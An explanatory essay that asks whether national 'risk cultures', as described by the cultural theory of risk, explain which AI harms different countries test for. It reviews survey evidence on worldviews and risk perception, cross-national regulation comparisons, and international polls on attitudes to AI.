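# National risk cultures and which AI failures get tested

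## What is a national risk culture, and what would it predict about AI?

A national risk culture is a stable, shared pattern in which dangers a country treats as serious. The idea that countries have such patterns is only a hypothesis. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives researchers a new way to test it, because governments have had just a few years to decide which of AI's many possible harms to look for, and their choices have differed. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first test it for output that threatens state power, social stability or official values. In Britain, a government institute tests advanced models for, among other dangers, abilities that could help them escape human control. Each country may be testing for what its people and institutions fear most, and those fears may come from how each society organises itself.

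Engineers usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Risk perception is people's judgement of how serious a danger is, which may be very different from that product. A failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system can cause harm, such as leaking private data or escaping human control. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that measures how often a model shows given failure modes, or how capable it is of producing them. To measure how often a chatbot uses abusive language, for example, testers give it thousands of prompts and count the abusive replies. For a harm that may not have happened yet, testers can measure capability by giving the model a task, such as copying itself to another computer, and seeing how far it gets.

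Much of the comparison between countries concerns two harms, loss of control and social-order harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Social-order harm is what a state defines as damage to public order, political stability or official values. Because each state sets its own definition, a chatbot's accurate account of a banned protest movement may count as a failure in Beijing but a good answer in Stockholm.

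At least four groups within a country can rank AI harms differently: the public, the press, the experts who build or study AI, and the state. Researchers learn about the public from surveys, the press from counts of news stories, experts from their papers and polls, and the state from laws and official tests. A ministry can require tests for a harm that few citizens have heard of, and newspapers can extensively cover a harm that no official measures. A country's list of tests therefore may not show what its people fear, and a national average may not show what a particular citizen fears. Inferring an individual's views from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

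### Grid, group and the four worldviews

The best-known attempt to explain why societies fear different things is the cultural theory of risk, which the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people choose which dangers to fear in ways that defend their preferred social order. Douglas had already devised a way to sort social orders along two dimensions, grid and group.

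Group is how strongly a collective binds its members. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory* (online 2023), Douglas puts the believer who attends worship once a year at the low end and the convent, which takes up a member's whole life, at the high end. Grid is how far rules and rank fix a person's role. Douglas illustrates it with two kinds of family borrowed from the sociologist Basil Bernstein. In the high-grid household, the youngest child goes to bed first without discussion, everyone has a set seat at the table, and age and sex decide who does which chore. In the low-grid household, children negotiate their own bedtimes and may challenge any rule.

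Crossing the two dimensions gives four kinds of social setting. Each has an outlook that supports it, which cultural theorists call a worldview.

- Hierarchists (high grid, high group) belong to a ranked whole in which everyone has a place. They value order and tradition and trust the people in charge. A civil service is the standard example.
- Egalitarians (low grid, high group) belong to a close community without ranks, and they distrust the unequal world outside it. Religious sects and many protest groups fit.
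- Individualists (low grid, low group) make their own bargains and compete. Their natural setting is the market.
- Fatalists (high grid, low group) live under rules that other people make and have no group to back them. Douglas lists prisoners, the very poor and, a little mischievously, the Queen of England, whose life protocol hedged around.

Each worldview also includes a belief about how much disturbance nature can withstand. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, describe how these beliefs are usually drawn, as a ball on a surface. For individualists, the ball sits in a deep bowl and rolls back however hard anyone pushes it. For egalitarians, it balances on a dome, and a nudge sends it off for good. Hierarchists see a dip between two ridges, where the ball is safe within limits that somebody competent has to find and enforce. Fatalists see a flat table on which the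 ball may roll anywhere. The same four pictures can also describe attitudes to AI, a technology whose limits nobody knows.

### How blame defends a way of life

Douglas thought that blame linked people's worldviews to their fears. The Hima, a cattle-keeping people in Uganda, believed that cattle would sicken and die if women came into contact with them. Cattle do sicken and die, but the taboo let people blame this real danger on anyone who crossed the line between men's and women's roles. Tansey and O'Riordan also retell a case from fourteenth-century Europe, where bad water was a constant danger but became a political matter only when the persecutors of the Jews accused them of poisoning the wells.

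Both cases follow the same steps. Something harmful happens, or might happen, and its cause is open to dispute. Members of a group blame it on conduct that breaks the group's rules. This gives them grounds to punish or restrict that conduct, which strengthens the rule. Blame can also damage a group. According to the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, anyone who links a group's characteristic behaviour to collective harm threatens that way of life and the people at the top of it. So the theory has to explain which risks people overlook as well as which ones they fear.

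Pollution was Douglas and Wildavsky's main case. Their theory predicts that individualists will dismiss warnings about industry because accepting them would bring restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists will also dismiss them, because they hear an accusation that society's leaders are incompetent. Egalitarians will readily believe the warnings because they see industry as a source of unjust inequality. Douglas and Wildavsky added a second, organisational reason for egalitarians to believe them. A voluntary group without ranks struggles to keep its members, and a vast outside danger gives them a reason to stay.

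Critics object to explaining a group's fears by their usefulness to the group, because a belief can be useful without its usefulness causing anyone to hold it. Kahan tries to avoid this problem by starting from individual psychology, using processes that the psychologist Paul Slovic and others had identified in studies of how people judge hazards. The objection is serious for AI. Evidence that China's chatbot tests protect the ruling party's authority would not show that a shared culture produced them.

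### Worldviews, survey scales and national averages

Researchers have turned the theory into surveys in different ways, which matters when comparing countries. Wildavsky's student Karl Dake gave respondents a separate score for each worldview. One person could score as both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, leaving researchers with no prediction about that person's fears. Kahan's version, cultural cognition, places each respondent at a single point on a map with two scales, hierarchy against egalitarianism and individualism against communitarianism. In the high-grid, low-group corner, Kahan replaces the fatalist with a cowboy who resents outside interference but runs his own ranch by strict rank. The cowboy worries little about the methane from his cattle and a good deal about social deviance.

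Kahan and his colleagues built these scales for Americans, and the questions concern American disputes over welfare cheats, the women's rights movement, and whether government interferes too much. Douglas noted their American feel. Kahan suspects the scales would work poorly in translation, but he doesn't consider this much of a problem because they were meant to explain disputes within the United States.

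The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede instead scored countries on dimensions he derived from surveys of IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973. They include individualism, acceptance of unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance, which is roughly how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) applied this approach to AI in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI*, studying how uncertainty avoidance relates to Europeans' perceptions of AI risk and to the kind of regulation they prefer. Two of Hofstede's dimensions closely resemble grid and group, but researchers in his tradition regard a nation as uniform enough to describe with an average, whereas cultural theorists start from conflict inside the nation.

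Douglas writes that all four kinds of culture are normally present in any community and that each defines itself against the others. *How to Test Cultural Theory* (Verweij, Luan and Nowacki, 2011) lists among the theory's hypotheses that everything organised, from a single person to the whole world, combines all four ways of life in a constantly changing mix. David Ostrander, an early contributor, warned that grid and group apply to social environments and cannot distinguish whole societies. Cultural theory therefore predicts national risk cultures only with the further assumption that, in each country, one worldview dominates the institutions that decide which dangers count.

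Many scholars have made some such assumption. Swedlow (2011), in *A Cultural Theory of Politics*, considers the theory well suited to comparing nations and cites studies of budgets, environmental regulation and democratic institutions. The political scientist Charles Lockhart used the theory to contrast the United States with Sweden, Canada, France and Japan on taxation, medical care, abortion and immigration. Grendstad (2001), in *Nordic cultural baselines*, drew on surveys from all five Nordic countries. But Maleki and Hendriks (2015), in *Grid, Group, and Grade*, see "grave challenges" in comparing countries this way, because some measurements combine unrelated attributes under the names of grid and group. Two studies could therefore classify France differently simply because they measured different attributes.

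### Predictions for AI

Douglas and Wildavsky wrote about nuclear power and pollution. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses their theory as a reason to expect that American adults' views on AI will be related to their views on driving safety. None of these scholars made the country-level predictions below, which are extrapolated from the theory.

Hierarchists believe social order depends on people respecting rank and officials staying in charge. They should therefore worry most about AI that causes disorder or undermines authority, such as a chatbot that spreads rumours, mocks leaders or teaches users to ignore official guidance. Unequal treatment by a government scoring system should trouble them less, because a hierarchy already treats people according to status.

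Egalitarians should see in AI much of what they saw in nuclear power, a technology that a few large firms and governments control and that could cause a disaster that can't be undone. AI is also used to sort people, such as applicants for jobs and loans. Concentrated power, discrimination and irreversible catastrophe should therefore worry them most.

Individualists would probably fear restrictions on AI more than AI itself. Licences, speech rules and bans on sharing models all interfere with free exchange, and individualists would see warnings of catastrophe as a pretext for imposing them. They would still object to harms that violate a person's property or choices, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

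Fatalists should have no strong ranking of AI dangers, because they would see AI's effects as a matter of luck and no harm as deserving more preparation than another. In a survey, they would rate every harm about the same or answer erratically. Verweij and colleagues also warn that fatalists' distrust may keep them from answering honestly, or at all.

| Worldview | AI harms they should rank high | AI harms they should rank low | Countries usually placed here |
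|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Disorder; defied authority; systems that officials cannot supervise | Discrimination by official systems; state surveillance | China, Japan, Singapore |
| Egalitarian | Concentrated power; discrimination; irreversible catastrophe | Disrespect for officials; lost competitiveness | Sweden, Norway, Denmark |
| Individualist | Censorship and heavy regulation; then fraud and theft of data | Speculative catastrophe; inequality | United States, Britain |
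| Fatalist | No stable ranking | No stable ranking | No whole country; poor or excluded groups in many |

The last column is the least certain. Its placements are common shorthand, based more on related measures such as Hofstede's than on any agreed measurement of grid and group. Douglas does offer modern Japanese families as an example of control by position, but she was describing family life, not government. The American entry leaves out even more, because worldviews differ by party and ideology. Using annual national surveys from 2011 to 2022 with 24,870 respondents, Swedlow, Ripberger and Yuan, in *A Cultural Theory of the Culture Wars*, found egalitarians and, less often, fatalists among liberals and Democrats, and individualists and, less often, hierarchists among conservatives and Republicans. A change of government in Washington could therefore bring a different worldview to power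 without any change in the national culture.

The theory also predicts that fears will occur together, because a worldview shapes fears of every kind. Officials who worry about disorder from chatbots should also worry about disorder from films, rallies and foreign news. This prediction is easier to check than the placements.

### Where the predictions run together

China fits the table, but Britain fits it less well. If Britain is an individualist country, its officials should be sceptical of warnings about AI escaping human control, but they fund tests for it. A defender of the theory can reply that the civil servants who run the tests work in a hierarchy, and hierarchists like to keep things under supervision. That is a fair reading of a theory about institutions, but Chinese regulators work in a hierarchy too, so the reply leaves the difference between the two countries unexplained.

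Loss of control poses a deeper problem for the theory because it suits two worldviews equally well. To a hierarchist, an AI system that ignores its operators is a disobedient subordinate, and the remedy is stronger supervision by competent people. To an egalitarian, it is an irreversible catastrophe that a small elite has imposed on everyone else in pursuit of profit or power. Harm to children also suits both worldviews. Hierarchists can see it as a threat to parental authority and to the proper upbringing of the young (one of Dake's survey items for hierarchy was a complaint that young people have too little discipline), while egalitarians can see it as companies exploiting people who cannot defend themselves. The theory therefore fits whether Sweden and China both put child safety near the top or only one of them does.

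Kahan argues that the same worldview need not produce the same fears everywhere. He asks why hierarchists in England and the United States should take the same view of guns when the two countries' histories differ so much. The point is sensible, and it makes the theory more believable as a description of how people think. But it also makes the theory even harder to refute, because anyone whose prediction fails can always appeal to some part of a country's history.

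Two things make the theory's predictions more specific. First, some harms separate the worldviews better than others: discrimination against minorities should mainly alarm egalitarians, political dissent mainly hierarchists, and official interference with speech mainly individualists. Evidence on those harms should count for more than evidence on loss of control or harm to children. Second, the theory works through blame, so who is accused and what remedy is proposed matter as much as the harm. A law on children and chatbots that restores parents' authority over what their children see looks hierarchist, while one that attacks the companies' business model looks egalitarian. Many real laws do both, so this will not settle every case.

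### What would count against it

In *Grid-group cultural theory*, Mamadouh (1999) distinguishes scholars who use the theory as a heuristic for sorting arguments from those who see it as a full explanation. Unlike a heuristic, which can only be more or less useful, the claim that culture explains which AI harms a country puts first can be false, and three results would count against it.

If the public, the press and officials in China, Sweden and the United States all ranked the same harms in the same order, there would be no national difference for culture to explain. Agreement on a single harm would not be enough to show this, since nearly everyone dislikes fraud.

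Large disagreements within countries would also count against the idea of a national risk culture. If Americans differed from one another about AI far more than the average American differs from the average Swede, we could predict little about what people fear from their nationality. The same comparison applies to institutions. Two agencies in one capital might disagree more about which tests they want than two similar agencies in different capitals. Cultural theory could still hold, and even gain support, if worldviews explained the disagreements inside each country. Its record on older hazards gives some idea of how much worldviews usually explain.

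Third, a national risk culture should usually change slowly, because national values tend to shift over decades, largely as one generation replaces another. Cultural theorists do allow for quicker change. Swedlow describes cultures as theories about how the world works, which people test in everyday life, and events that their culture can't explain may push them towards a rival one. Such a shift should follow an event that contradicted the old worldview, and it should change attitudes to many risks at once. If a government reorders its list of AI tests within a year or two of an election or a scandal, but its policies on pollution, guns and food safety stay the same, the cause is something that changes faster than culture.

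## How well did the theory predict other fears, within and between countries?

Researchers began testing the cultural theory of risk with surveys around 1990, on hazards from nuclear power to mugging. People's worldviews usually correlate with the fears the theory predicts, but only weakly. There is less evidence from comparisons between countries, and most of it is about how much people worry overall, whereas the theory predicts which dangers they single out.

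### Dake's scales and a test in Norwich

Most of these surveys use or adapt Karl Dake's worldview questions. In a 1991 study, Dake asked Americans how much they agreed with his statements about society and how concerned they were about 36 public problems. Lord (2018) recounts the results in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, a Cardiff University doctoral thesis. Hierarchists worried more about declining moral values, egalitarians about nuclear energy, and individualists about federal overregulation. Worldviews were more closely related to these concerns than personality or political orientation were.

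Dake's questions probably made some of these results too easy to get. Asking people whether federal overregulation worries them comes close to asking whether they are individualists. Nuclear power is a better test, because researchers can ask people whether they want incomes to be more equal without mentioning reactors.

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, used a modified version of Dake's scales in the English city of Norwich. Interviewers knocked on doors in four neighbourhoods, from a council-built estate to avenues of very large houses, and offered £5 for an interview that lasted almost an hour. The 131 participants rated how risky each of thirteen hazards was, how many people it killed, how many it injured, how much it harmed things other than people, and how acceptable the risk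 was.

The researchers wrote down 25 predictions from cultural theory while designing the survey, and 18 of them held. Egalitarians gave high risk ratings to nuclear power and the thinning ozone layer, and hierarchists to mugging and terrorism. Individualists were relaxed about environmental threats and about personal risks such as alcohol. Of the other seven predictions, three showed no relationship and four were the opposite of what the survey found. Cultural theorists had expected individualists to dread war because it wrecks markets and contracts, but in Norwich individualists worried about it less than other people did. Marris and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the war in the Balkans, which was then in the news and had hardly touched the British economy. That may be right, but explanations like this are easy to find after the results are known.

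The ratings of car driving were a more useful surprise. Individualists rated it as a low risk, apparently because they were thinking of crashes, which they felt able to avoid. Egalitarians rated it as a high risk when asked about harm to things other than people, and discussion groups confirmed that they were thinking of exhaust fumes and road building. The two groups were partly disagreeing about what the danger was. People asked to rate "the risk of AI" in a survey could also have different dangers in mind.

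None of the links between worldviews and risk ratings was strong. The highest correlation in Norwich was 0.34, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the worldview and the risk rating had in common, about 11%. Marris and colleagues put more weight on the number of statistically significant correlations, which was 77 out of 260, when chance alone would produce about 13. But the tests overlapped, so one real relationship could count several times. For instance, average ratings for deaths and for injuries were almost interchangeable.

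Few people in the Norwich sample fit clearly into a single worldview. Only 14% scored above the midpoint on exactly one worldview scale. They were fourteen egalitarians, three hierarchists and one individualist, with no fatalists. Nearly everyone else held a mixture of worldviews.

### Sjöberg's objection

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded from much the same evidence that the theory was wrong. In his review of later, mainly European surveys, worldviews explained only about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. But most of those surveys used a British version of Dake's scales, and the originals might work better in the United States, for which they were written. For *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), Sjöberg therefore gave Dake's original questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. They rated Dake's 36 public concerns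 and 51 specific risks that Dake had not asked about.

The pattern of correlations closely matched Dake's. On average, the three worldview scales together explained 9.3% of the variance in the concerns and 3.4% in the risk ratings. They best predicted concern about poverty, racial injustice and civil liberties, none of which is a technological hazard. Egalitarianism correlated at 0.59 with concern about racial injustice, but only 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology. If the same holds for AI, worldviews should predict worry about biased hiring software better than worry about software that escapes its operators' control.

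Sjöberg also compared which of the 36 concerns each scale predicted, and the result is worse for the theory than the small percentages. The results for the hierarchy and individualism scales had a correlation of 0.96. The egalitarian scale showed nearly the opposite pattern, which was almost identical to that of an ordinary measure of political liberalism. The churchgoers of Fresno lay roughly along a line from left to right instead of dividing into several worldviews, each with its own fears. The predictions for AI depend on hierarchists and individualists having different fears, with hierarchists fearing disorder and individualists fearing the controls that would prevent it.

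People's trust in officials, their general dissatisfaction with life, and their ratings of all the other risks and concerns predicted fear much better than worldviews did. Together, these explained 48% of the variance in risk ratings in Sjöberg's analysis, and adding the worldview scales raised that figure by less than one percentage point. But much of the 48% arises because a person who gives most hazards a high risk rating will probably give another one a high rating too, which helps predict the rating but does little to explain it.

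Marris and colleagues make a similar point in the theory's defence. In Norwich, people's beliefs about a hazard, such as how much dread it inspired or how severe its effects would be, explained up to half of the variance in how risky they rated it. But dread and severity are very nearly what people mean by risk, so the match is unsurprising. The worldview questions did not mention risk, health, technology or the environment, so it is more interesting that they predicted anything about ozone. Worldviews may also affect risk ratings through those beliefs. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues*, a 2024 study of 629 people in France, found that worldviews were associated with beliefs about whether a hazard was dreadful, costly or likely to affect many people, and that these beliefs were associated with how risky it seemed. The pattern depended largely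 on the hazard. The study also treated hierarchists and individualists as a single group, much as Sjöberg's results would suggest.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Wen Xue and colleagues combined seventeen studies that had used Dake's scales or variants of them to predict fears about the environment. According to Lord, the mean correlation was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. All three have the sign that the theory predicts, but they are small. If egalitarianism and environmental worry both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56 in every 100 people in the more egalitarian half of the population are also in the more worried half, compared with about 44 in 100 of the less egalitarian half. That difference is useful for polling large groups but too small to predict what a particular person fears.

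### A wrong theory or a bad questionnaire?

The theory's defenders blame the measurements. Marris and colleagues thought better questions would produce stronger correlations, and the American researchers Branden Johnson and Brendon Swedlow also suspect that the results are modest because the theory is hard to turn into survey questions.

Sjöberg answered the simplest form of this argument. Questions that measure a worldview unreliably add random noise, which weakens correlations, but statisticians can estimate by how much. They divide the explained variance by the scale's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing. With a reliability of about 0.7, an explained variance of 5% becomes about 7%. Sjöberg gives the same corrected figure for the surveys he reviewed, so random noise can't be hiding a strong effect.

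However, the correction doesn't help when a scale consistently measures the wrong thing. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) summarises work on this problem by Swedlow, Johnson and others, which found that three common sets of worldview questions all failed to cover what the theory says worldviews contain. Johnson and Swedlow also found that different ways of sorting people by worldview gave significantly different levels of support for each worldview, even though they put most individuals in the same category.

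The questionnaires also leave out half of the theory, the social settings to which worldviews belong. Before turning to risk, a full test would have to measure how people live and work together and show that these arrangements fall into four types, each with its own worldview. Marris and colleagues complain that Dake went straight from opinions about society to opinions about hazards. Cultural theorists also disagree about whether a person keeps one worldview everywhere. Douglas tended to think so, while Michael Thompson, another of the theory's founders, thinks people may change worldview as they move between the office, the family and the football club. If Thompson is right, a doorstep interview records only one of a person's several worldviews.

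This defence is reasonable, but if the surveys are too crude to refute the theory, they are also too crude to support it, and the eighteen successful predictions in Norwich lose much of their value. No experiment has settled the question either. Lord tried, using a new set of British worldview questions with 594 participants. Lord reminded some of them of their own mortality and presented them with egalitarian ideas, expecting this to make them more egalitarian. Their worldviews did not change, so the experiment could not show whether changing a worldview changes a fear.

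### Arkansas and Seoul

Comparing countries requires questions that mean the same thing in each. Borozdina and colleagues checked this by putting the same twelve statements, three for each worldview, to 558 people in Arkansas in the winter of 2015–16 and to 1,374 people in Seoul in the summer of 2019. In both online surveys, respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7. One egalitarian statement was that society works best if power is shared equally. The researchers then tried to predict people's political ideology, how fragile they thought nature was, and how concerned they were about the environment.

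| | Arkansas | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the egalitarianism scale | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Reliability of the individualism scale | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Reliability of the hierarchism scale | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Reliability of the fatalism scale | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Variance explained in political ideology | 23% | 5% |
| Variance explained in the perceived fragility of nature | 12% | 3% |
| Variance explained in environmental concern | 13% | 15% |

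Three of the four scales worked about as well in Seoul as in Arkansas, or slightly worse, but the reliability of the hierarchism scale fell from 0.68 in Arkansas to 0.36 in Seoul. On a three-statement scale, a reliability of 0.68 means that answers to two statements correlate at about 0.4 on average. At 0.36 the average correlation is about 0.16, so in Seoul, agreement with one hierarchist statement barely predicts answers to the other two.

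In Arkansas, people who agreed with one of these three statements tended to agree with the others: society is in trouble because people do not obey those in authority; the best way to get ahead is to do what you are told; and society needs strict, swift punishment for rule-breakers. In Seoul, people who agreed with the second statement tended to agree with the individualist ones. They may have read it as advice on how to compete, since it mentions getting ahead. Agreement with the first statement was linked partly to individualism and partly to egalitarianism. Only the third statement clearly belonged to a separate dimension resembling hierarchism, and people who scored high on that dimension tended to reject the first statement.

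This makes the predictions from Seoul hard to interpret. Hierarchism was the strongest predictor of environmental concern there, but had no significant effect in Arkansas. Individualists in Arkansas were less concerned about the environment than other people, as the theory predicts, but individualists in Seoul were more concerned. These could be real differences between Americans and Koreans, or the result of giving the same names to different mixtures of opinions.

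Worldviews also predicted much less in Seoul for every outcome except environmental concern, two of the three. All the percentages in the table include the effects of age, gender, income and education, so the worldviews' own share is smaller. The comparison is between one mostly rural state and one enormous capital, surveyed more than three years apart, so it can't show what is true of the United States and South Korea as a whole.

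The American questions for hierarchism, the worldview that commentators most often attribute to East Asia, did not work in an East Asian city. This casts doubt on any ranking of countries by how hierarchist they are. Borozdina and colleagues leave open whether the theory or the questionnaire is to blame, but a study in Beijing suggests it is the questionnaire. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues put a larger pool of questions from Dake and Dan Kahan to 515 residents. The answers fitted best into four dimensions, the number the theory calls for.

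Borozdina and colleagues found a difference between places that worldviews did not explain. Among people with average scores on the four worldview scales, those in Seoul rated nature as less fragile than those in Arkansas did, by about two-thirds of a point on an eleven-point scale. The difference might have come from recent events, the wording of the translation, or different habits in using rating scales.

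### Whole countries

Much larger studies use national averages, usually on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The largest, *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, published in *Management Science*, covers 150,000 people in 142 countries. Its data come from the World Risk Poll, in which the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, asks people about the dangers of daily life. People in more individualist countries saw less risk, even after the researchers accounted for people's own experience of harm. That adjustment matters because someone who has been poisoned by bad water has good reason to fear it in any country.

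Individualist and collectivist countries differ in many ways besides culture, so the researchers also looked at immigrants and their children. Immigrants in the same country deal with the same police, hospitals and food inspectors. If their fears still differ according to the country their families came from, the families probably brought the difference with them. The researchers found the same pattern among immigrants, but it was weaker. This is the best evidence here that culture itself has some effect on how risky the world seems, though the weaker pattern suggests that living conditions explain some of the difference between countries.

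The Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR), at the National University of Singapore, used the same poll, so its results are not independent confirmation. It averaged more than 95,000 answers by country, across 86 countries, and compared the averages with Hofstede's dimensions. IPUR's 2020 report, *Risk and Culture* (unrelated to Douglas and Wildavsky's book of that name), also found lower perceived risk in individualist countries, such as Australia, Britain and Canada, than in collectivist ones, such as Colombia, Vietnam and Indonesia. Perceived risk was also lower where the press was freer, and higher in countries that score high on what Hofstede called masculinity, roughly a preference for competition and achievement over care. The report does not give the size of any of these effects. It does not identify uncertainty avoidance, the dimension that sounds most relevant to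 risk, as a predictor.

Both studies have a more basic limitation as evidence for a national risk culture. They measure the overall level of worry about a handful of everyday hazards, which in IPUR's case were food, water, crime, severe weather, household appliances and mental health. If Colombians rated every hazard ten points higher than Australians did, the two countries would still rank the hazards in the same order, whereas cultural theory predicts different orders. A government choosing which AI failures to test for first also needs a ranking, and it can't get one from a finding that its citizens are generally worried.

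### From a country's average to a person's fears

Even if researchers had found a solid difference in worldview between two countries, it would not prove that people in one country fear different things from people in the other. That inference would be an ecological fallacy, and an invented example shows how far off it could be.

Suppose two countries have equal populations, and egalitarianism follows a bell curve with the same spread in each, but the average is 0.3 standard deviations higher in one. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how far people spread around their average.) Each country's average is then 0.15 from the combined average, so the variance between the countries is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225, compared with a variance of 1 within each. Nationality therefore accounts for about 2% of the total variance, and differences among people in the same country account for the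 other 98%.

Suppose that a person who is one standard deviation more egalitarian is 0.3 standard deviations more afraid of some hazard. This is a generous assumption, since Xue and colleagues' average for environmental risks was 0.20. Multiplying it by the 0.3 standard deviation difference in egalitarianism between the two countries gives a difference in fear of 0.09 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each country, the person from the more egalitarian country would be more afraid about 52 or 53 times in 100.

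A survey of ten thousand people in each country would easily detect that difference, because individual quirks average out in a large sample. Newspapers could then correctly report that one nation was more afraid than the other. Across fifty such countries, the national averages of egalitarianism and fear might fall almost perfectly along a line, yet readers could learn almost nothing from them about any particular citizen.

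Marris and colleagues found the same problem in real answers, though they averaged them by hazard instead of by country. Hazards that Norwich residents considered more unfair on average were also less acceptable to them on average, with a correlation of 0.78. But when the researchers compared individuals' answers about one hazard at a time, the relationship appeared for only four of the thirteen hazards. The correlation between averages therefore doesn't establish that people reject a risk when they consider it unfair.

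Real countries may differ more than the invented ones. *Cultural Worldviews and Environmental Risk Perception* used the European Values Survey to score 33 European states on grid and group, and reports that the differences between countries were greater than those within them. But the study averaged individual answers into national indexes, which hides most of the disagreement among individuals, so its result is weak evidence against the example's 2%.

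Worldviews could have a small effect on individuals and still have a larger one on institutions. The example assumes that worldviews act on each person separately. But a modest egalitarian majority could elect a government that writes the school curriculum and decides which hazards get their own agency, and everyone in the country, egalitarian or not, would then hear more about those hazards. Inferring that nations must be alike because worldviews barely separate individuals would be the same fallacy in reverse. Researchers have to look at what states do to see whether countries have risk cultures at the level of the state.

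### Is Europe more cautious than America?

Regulation is one way to compare fears between countries. Many commentators have thought that Europe bans a product until someone proves it safe, while the United States waits for proof of harm. Others have claimed the reverse. Each side could cite famous cases, but these are weak evidence of an overall difference because people remember the hazards on which the two differ.

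Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and Michael Rogers compared several such cases in 2002 and found that neither Europe nor the United States was consistently stricter. The stricter side varied even between two uncertain dangers connected with cattle. Europe had been stricter about growth hormones in beef, while the United States had been stricter about the chance that donated blood could carry the human form of mad cow disease, and turned away donors who had spent long periods in Britain.

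Wiener, James Hammitt, Swedlow and other colleagues published a broader comparison, *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, in 2005. They listed almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment and drew 100 at random, so that famous disputes would not dominate. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly. Averaged over the 100 risks, neither side was significantly more precautionary. Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change.

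An average near zero could hide two coherent cultures, each strict about its own family of dangers. The comparison doesn't exclude this possibility, which is the one most favourable to cultural theory. But it does rule out the simpler idea that a few well-known bans show how cautious a country is in general. For example, someone who knew only that Europe had kept hormones out of its beef would have guessed wrongly about how strict it was with blood.

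## Do people and newspapers in different countries worry about different AI harms?

Most opinion polls about AI, like the World Risk Poll on everyday hazards, measure how worried people are better than they measure which harms worry them most. Two groups can differ greatly in overall optimism but still rank their hopes and fears in much the same order. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States whether AI would have a positive effect on ten areas of life over the next twenty years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from Stanford University, includes the results. The experts were much more optimistic: 73% expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. But both groups were most hopeful about medical care and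 least hopeful about elections, news and personal relationships. The two groups' rankings of the ten areas, from most to least hopeful, have a correlation of about 0.92.

### How worried is each country?

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and another 5,023 in the United States. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that concern outweighed excitement in every country surveyed except Israel and South Korea.

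Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did. Its 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI drew on, covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. 59% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Europeans and North Americans were generally less excited and more nervous. In the United States, 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore.

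Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so people can report both. Its *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the 32-country AI Monitor, reports that attitudes have changed little since 2023. People under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%). These shares total 108%, so at least 8% must have been both.

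Differences in wording like this can produce opposite headlines. In September 2026, two American pollsters published 37-country surveys within a week of each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. More adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Both headlines can be right, because a person may expect layoffs and still feel hopeful about AI. The pollsters also agreed on where worry was greatest. Pew found it especially widespread in high-income countries, and Gallup found high levels in the West.

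The British research firm Public First found a similar divide when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

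This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the World Risk Poll, where people in Britain and Canada saw less everyday risk than people in Vietnam and Indonesia. A country's anxiety about danger in general would therefore be a poor predictor of its anxiety about AI.

Some countries' positions also depend on the poll. Brazilians were among the most concerned people in Pew's 2025 survey but among the most hopeful in Public First's. Italians were also among the most concerned in Pew's survey. But when YouGov, a British polling company, surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025, Italians and other Western Europeans were more positive than people in the English-speaking countries. The pollsters asked different questions, so these results can all be right, but a ranking of countries by their worry about AI depends on the question asked.

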